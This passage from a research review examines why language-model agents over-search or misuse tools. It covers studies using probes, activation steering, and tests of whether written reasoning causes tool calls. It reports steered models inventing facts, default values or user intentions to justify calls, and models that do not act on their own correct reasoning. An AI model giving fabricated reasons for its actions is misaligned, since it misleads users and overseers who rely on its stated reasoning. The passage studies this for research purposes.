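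Zhang and colleagues also built a research system that judges search results in a fresh context, without the model's earlier actions. On a test of 165 research questions, removing this step lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of only four questions. As another remedy, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on the decision to open a page, search again or stop, and it did almost equally well in both forms.

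### Repeated searches and a key that opens nothing

A tool can work correctly and still return nothing new, for example when a model runs the same search twice. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, examined 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches about the same item. In 9% of them, the second differed from the first only in word order, formatting or synonyms. One model searched for Turkey's real GDP growth in 2025, then searched the same words in a different order.

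A second search might have been worthwhile if the new wording returned different pages. When the researchers told two models not to repeat equivalent searches, the share of repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen3-30B but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Neither change suggests that the models treated repetition as something they could avoid. Still, most of their follow-up searches changed the request, so exact repetition accounts for a small part of over-searching.

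In the same study, some models passed each question to a second copy of themselves, which searched and reported back. The first copy sometimes immediately sent the same question again. Stojanovska and colleagues found this happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about recent ones. The rates for all answers, right or wrong, were almost the same (6.6% for older facts and 8.6% for recent ones), so the models did not mainly repeat the questions whose answers needed checking.

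Open disagreement was much more closely related to whether the answer was correct. The first copy questioned or rejected 2.6% to 3.2% of all answers but only 0.2% to 0.3% of the correct ones. Claude and Qwen did most of the disagreeing while the two OpenAI models did most of the repeating, so this doesn't show that one model both knew which answers were wrong and rechecked the right ones. A repeat can also be a reasonable check, because the first copy saw only the answer and not the pages it was based on.

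In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model could see the whole maze, so it had nothing to learn by picking up a key. When no door needed the key, the model seldom made a wrong move, but 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected from a model with no preference.

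Taking the key on an equally short route adds no steps, so that choice alone is not a mistake. The wrong moves are stronger evidence, although some of them would have led towards the key by chance. They suggest that an object that is usually useful can attract a model even when it doesn't help with the task. Search results might attract models in a similar way, but a key is an object to collect, not a source of information, so this experiment supports the habit view only by analogy.

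### Training a model to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to recognize when they know enough. They used simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient, and measured how often a separate model diagnosed the patient correctly after each exchange. They looked for an exchange that raised this rate by at least 50 percentage points, then replaced it with a different question and answer that left the rate below 30%. The original conversation became an example of when to stop, and the altered one an example of when to continue. Each example also included a written explanation of the decision.

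The two conversations in a pair are equally long and differ only in the last exchange, so a model cannot tell them apart by counting questions. In three conversations the researchers examined closely, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model rarely chose to stop, however much the patient had told it. After training on ordinary examples, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop at the exchanges that made a diagnosis possible.

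A test on 102 new conversations, half of them altered, gave similar results. The untrained model made the right choice 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. Training on the pairs without explanations raised this to 85%. Training with explanations raised it only to 66%, although the explanations improved stopping in the researchers' other tests.

The ordinary examples show how training can produce a model that decides when to stop by the length of the conversation. Good conversations tend to end late, so length is an easy cue to learn, and a model that relies on it will often look sensible. The pairs removed this shortcut, and even a small model then learned to respond to the information. As with other retraining, this doesn't explain why the untrained model kept going. It also doesn't show that the trained model weighs what another question would add, because it could learn when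 to stop just by recognising a decisive answer.

### People also seek useless information

People sometimes look for information that cannot change what they should do. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron, Jane Beattie and John Hershey asked participants about medical tests for imaginary diseases. In one problem, a patient has an 80% chance of having one disease and otherwise has one of two rarer diseases. Each disease has its own treatment. A scan is positive for one of the rarer diseases and negative for the other, but for the common disease both results are equally likely. Out of every 100 such patients, 40 would have the common disease and test positive, while at most 20 would have a rarer disease and test positive. The same is true of negative results, so a doctor should treat the common disease either way. Many participants still thought the scan was worth doing.

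They had read and considered the problem, so they were probably not acting on reflex. They may have valued a more certain diagnosis for its own sake, or assumed that a relevant test must be useful. A model that keeps searching when the results cannot help could be making the same mistake. A useless search therefore does not prove habit, even if the model can say that the result was useless.

Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir (1998) found that pursuing useless information can also change decisions. Their participants often waited for a fact that would not have affected their decision had they known it from the start, then based their decision on it. Researchers could run the same comparison on models by putting a fact in the prompt for half the runs and letting the model search for it in the others. If the fact changes the answer only when the model has searched for it, useless searches distort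 answers as well as adding expense.

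## What internal states and stated reasons reveal about the decision to search

To investigate why a model searches, researchers can examine its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt, and the reasons it writes before it searches. Counting its searches doesn't show what led to them.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations at one layer, and label each question, for example by whether the model can answer it without a tool. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. If the sum also predicts the labels of new questions, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably predict a question's length even if length had no effect on whether the model searched.

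Activation steering, which Kumaran and colleagues used to change a model's confidence, can also test whether a direction in the activations affects tool calls. Researchers take the average difference between the activations in cases with and without a call, then add a multiple of it to the activations $h$ while the model processes a new question:

$$v = \mu_{\text{call}} - \mu_{\text{no call}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

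If the model calls tools more often when $\alpha$ is positive and less often when it is negative, the direction $v$ affects the decision. Researchers also test a random or unrelated vector, because any large disturbance might change the output.

### Needing a tool and calling it

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* defines the need for a tool separately for each model. The researchers had four models answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got that question wrong at least once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models called a tool they didn't need, or didn't call one they needed, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions, depending on the model.

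The study's counts also show how often each model called the tool when it needed it and when it didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic, needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed the tool. The calls depended only weakly on need, but enough to show that these models were not calling tools purely by reflex.

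Qwen3-8B tended to overuse the calculator and underuse the search tool. It called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed on 3.5%. For the search tool, the rates were 13.2% and 17.9%. Neither a general habit of calling tools nor a general belief that it knows little can explain both results. A habit specific to arithmetic could explain them, but so could a sensible expectation that a calculator is more reliable than a search engine.

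The mismatch rates overstate how often the models chose badly. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), so the study would often count it as needing a tool. The study's definition of need also doesn't account for whether the tool would help, and the study didn't penalize needless calls.

The researchers next trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. The action probe worked well on both arithmetic and factual questions. The need probe worked fairly well on arithmetic but less well on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to the difficulty. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. In the late layers, just before the model begins to respond, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so moving the activations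 towards "tool needed" would barely change the action probe's prediction. The same was true of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

This is less surprising than it sounds because the models' calls were only weakly related to need, so probes trained to predict the two would tend to point in different directions anyway. On arithmetic, the directions partly aligned in the middle layers of the two Qwen models. A model could use information about need there, while forming its decision, even if the two directions are perpendicular by the end.

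To locate the errors, the researchers compared actual need, the need probe's prediction and the model's action on each question. In most mismatches, the probe predicted need correctly but the model didn't act accordingly. This happened even when the probe's prediction was almost certain. The researchers conclude that models often recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it. If so, models misperceiving their own knowledge, as Zeng and colleagues claim they do, explains only a minority of these errors.

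I doubt that the probe's output can be treated as the model's own belief. The researchers trained the probe on measured need, so it may combine clues that the model never combines, such as the length of an expression and the size of its numbers. They acknowledge that their evidence about the need probe is only correlational.

The information is useful, though, whether or not the model uses it. Using the need probe to force or block calls reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found a similar gap between judgment and action in models that correctly judged search results useless but kept searching.

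### A default that some requests suppress

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" or "discuss". They tested Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, so the first token of its response showed whether it was calling a tool. They kept 500 pairs in which the model called the tool for verbs like "write" and replied in text for verbs like "discuss". They used 300 of these pairs to study the mechanism and 200 to test it.

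The researchers averaged the difference between the two kinds of request at layer 24. Adding the resulting vector to "discuss" requests raised the share of responses that opened with a tool call from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it from "write" requests lowered the share from 100% to 0%. After they adjusted its length, the same vector also switched calls on and off for web searches, database queries and emails.

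The vector was less effective in long telecom support sessions with many tools, where it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls and induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt scaffold to see what made the model call tools. The table gives the average probability that the model's response to a coding request began with a tool call. Analysis requests are those with verbs like "discuss".

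| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Without the tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which shows the model how to write a tool call, therefore creates the tendency to call tools. The tool descriptions make that tendency depend on the request, although some of their effect comes from making the prompt longer.

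Gong and colleagues also found that the model responded to "discuss" mainly by actively suppressing calls. Certain patterns in layers 20 to 23 were stronger on analysis requests and pushed the activations away from a call, while verbs like "write" largely left the default in place. When the researchers blocked the five patterns that suppressed calls most, the call rate on analysis requests rose to 25.5%. In all seven models they tested, analysis requests also shaped the vector more than "write" requests did.

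The last row of the table is the strongest sign of habit here. When the prompt contained only the format template and described no tools, the model almost always opened with a tool call, even for analysis requests. This resembles Bouton's finding that habits depend on context, with the template as the context. But the prompt is unusual, and a model could reasonably infer from a template for tool calls that it has tools.

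A default that some requests suppress may still serve a goal. A doctor who wants to make better diagnoses might order a blood test for every new patient unless there is a reason not to. Whether the default is a habit depends on what suppresses it. A goal-directed model would suppress a call when it predicted that the call would contribute little, whereas a model with two competing habits might suppress it whenever the request contained "discuss". The one-verb pairs can't distinguish these cases, because changing the verb changes both the wording and what the user wants, and a user who asks for a discussion may have no use for a tool call.

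The coding pairs also don't vary the price of a call, the usefulness of the tool or what the model already knows, which are most of what matters for search. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb had the intended effect. Although the vector also controls web searches, they caution that other kinds of request may produce the same internal state in a different way. A further experiment could keep a factual question fixed, raise the stated price of a search, and measure how far the activations move along the vector. This would reveal a response to price even if it was too small to stop the model from searching.

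### Whether knowledge still informs the decision

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found signs that a model's knowledge still affects whether it searches. Qwen3-4B almost never searched when asked about obscure subjects, though it answered only 29% of these questions correctly. They built a vector from the questions on which the model was most and least inclined to call any tool. Adding this vector to the model's internal representations raised accuracy to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question.

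The new searches were concentrated on subjects with few Wikipedia page views, which the model was less likely to know about. For example, the model was more likely to search for the sport that Miroslav Milutinović plays than for the capital of India. If the vector had simply triggered a reflex, the new searches should have been spread evenly over the questions. The researchers conclude that steering adds searches where the model can't answer from its own knowledge.

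That is some evidence that a model's knowledge can affect its decision even when it seldom searches. But page views are only a proxy for what a model knows, and a habit of searching for unfamiliar names would produce the same pattern. Before steering, the model's tendency to open with a tool call was nearly the same for popular and obscure subjects, so its knowledge may have had little influence on its ordinary decisions. The result also comes from only one model.

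In another experiment, Chen and colleagues set the activations to the same position along the vector for every question. Qwen3-4B's call rate then reached only 16%, compared with 82% when they added the vector, which preserved the differences between questions. They suggest the decision also depends on other information about each question, though the two methods may not have pushed the activations equally far.

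*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* reports that, across five open models, steering removed needless tool calls most effectively in areas where the models could reason well enough without a tool.

### Whether written reasons cause the call

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, often including a reason for searching. *RFEval* calls such reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the model's answer and influences it. Testing for influence requires an experiment. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step in an agent's reasoning with its contradiction and lets the agent continue from there. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes changes that should lead to a particular new answer and checks whether the model gives it. This is a stricter test than looking for a drop in accuracy, which garbled text could also cause.

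Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool, using activations from just before the models began to reason. When a random case that ended in a call was paired with a random case that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time, in both models and on both test sets. Its predictions also matched those of a probe applied at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

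Some decisions are easy, so a model can decide early without its reasoning being a pretence. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) makes this point about refusals, though it also finds that later reasoning rarely reverses the decision. In one of the tool-call cases, the user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool could set the volume, so the model could tell at once that the tool was no use.

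The researchers then steered the models. At the strongest setting, when the models wrote out their reasoning, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of the change. Steering with an unrelated vector changed none. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play "Baby Shark". When steered towards making a tool call, it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. On the same test set, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

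Esakkiraja and colleagues say that when steering changes whether a model calls a tool, the model often rationalises the change. But the researchers kept applying the steering vector while the models wrote their reasoning, so steering could have altered the reasoning, which then led to the call. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first. At the strongest setting, steering induced calls in 62% of cases with written reasoning and 29% without. Researchers could test whether the reasoning leads to the call by copying the steered reasoning into an unsteered session. If the model still called the tool, the written reasons would be enough to cause the call, even if they were poor.

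Other evidence suggests that what a model writes can change whether it searches. In the knowing-doing study, before models answered a question, researchers also asked them to write "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.1-8B wrote "no" for all 817 factual questions and then never searched, although it had searched on 220 of them when the researchers didn't ask. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, asking changed whether Qwen3-8B used the calculator. The written judgments poorly predicted whether the models needed a tool, but most models usually acted on them. Being asked may itself have caused some of the change, whatever the model wrote.

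*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which reasoning prevented a useful search. With reasoning switched on, an agent wrongly concluded that it couldn't reach an online document and gave up without searching.

The point at which a model makes its decision may depend on the model and the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied decisions about whether to intervene or abstain. When the model reasoned first, a probe's predictions of its decision were not much better than predictions from the text alone until near the end of the reasoning. When the model decided without reasoning, the probe could predict the decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything.

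### Correct reasons that the model doesn't follow

A model can also write a good reason for seeking information and then fail to seek it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models 50 rounds to choose among buttons with different average rewards. A player who always presses the best button so far may miss a better one. A standard method scores each button by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward. The bonus is larger for buttons tried less often, and the player presses the button with the highest score.

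The researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model write out this method, calculate the scores and choose. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the right button only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the first figure.)

A correct written argument for gathering information is therefore weak evidence that the model will act on it. Gemma 2 is old, and newer models may follow their reasoning more closely. Reasoning still had some effect. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 65% of them when they reasoned and about 25% when they didn't.

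Training with the game's rewards narrowed the gap between the reasoning and the choices. With a bonus for each untried button, the trained model tried 70% of the buttons instead of 50%. But that bonus, like the one Song and colleagues gave for searching, might only build a habit.

### What "let me verify" can prove

If a model writes "let me verify" and then searches, this shows that it can describe the search as a check, but not that it searched in order to check. GRPO with a reward for the final answer reinforces both the reasoning and the search, so the model may have learned the phrase and the search as a single sequence.

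Researchers could delete "let me verify" from the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. If it searches just as often, the sentence wasn't necessary. They could also replace the sentence with "I am certain of this, and no source could change my mind". If the model then searches less, its written reasoning affects the decision. But this wouldn't show that the model searches to serve a goal, because "let me verify" could be a cue that triggers a habit of searching.

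A more informative test is whether the search works as a check. Suppose a model recalls that a minor treaty dates from 1887, writes that it will verify the year, and searches an official archive. Researchers could have the archive return 1889. If the model regularly keeps its original answer in such cases, despite knowing that the archive is reliable, its searches aren't working as checks, even if it writes that it is verifying the year. If it switches to 1889, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that searches from habit may still read the results carefully. In another test, researchers could tell the model before it searches that the archive holds no treaties from the 1880s. A model that searches to verify the year should then look elsewhere or answer without searching the archive.
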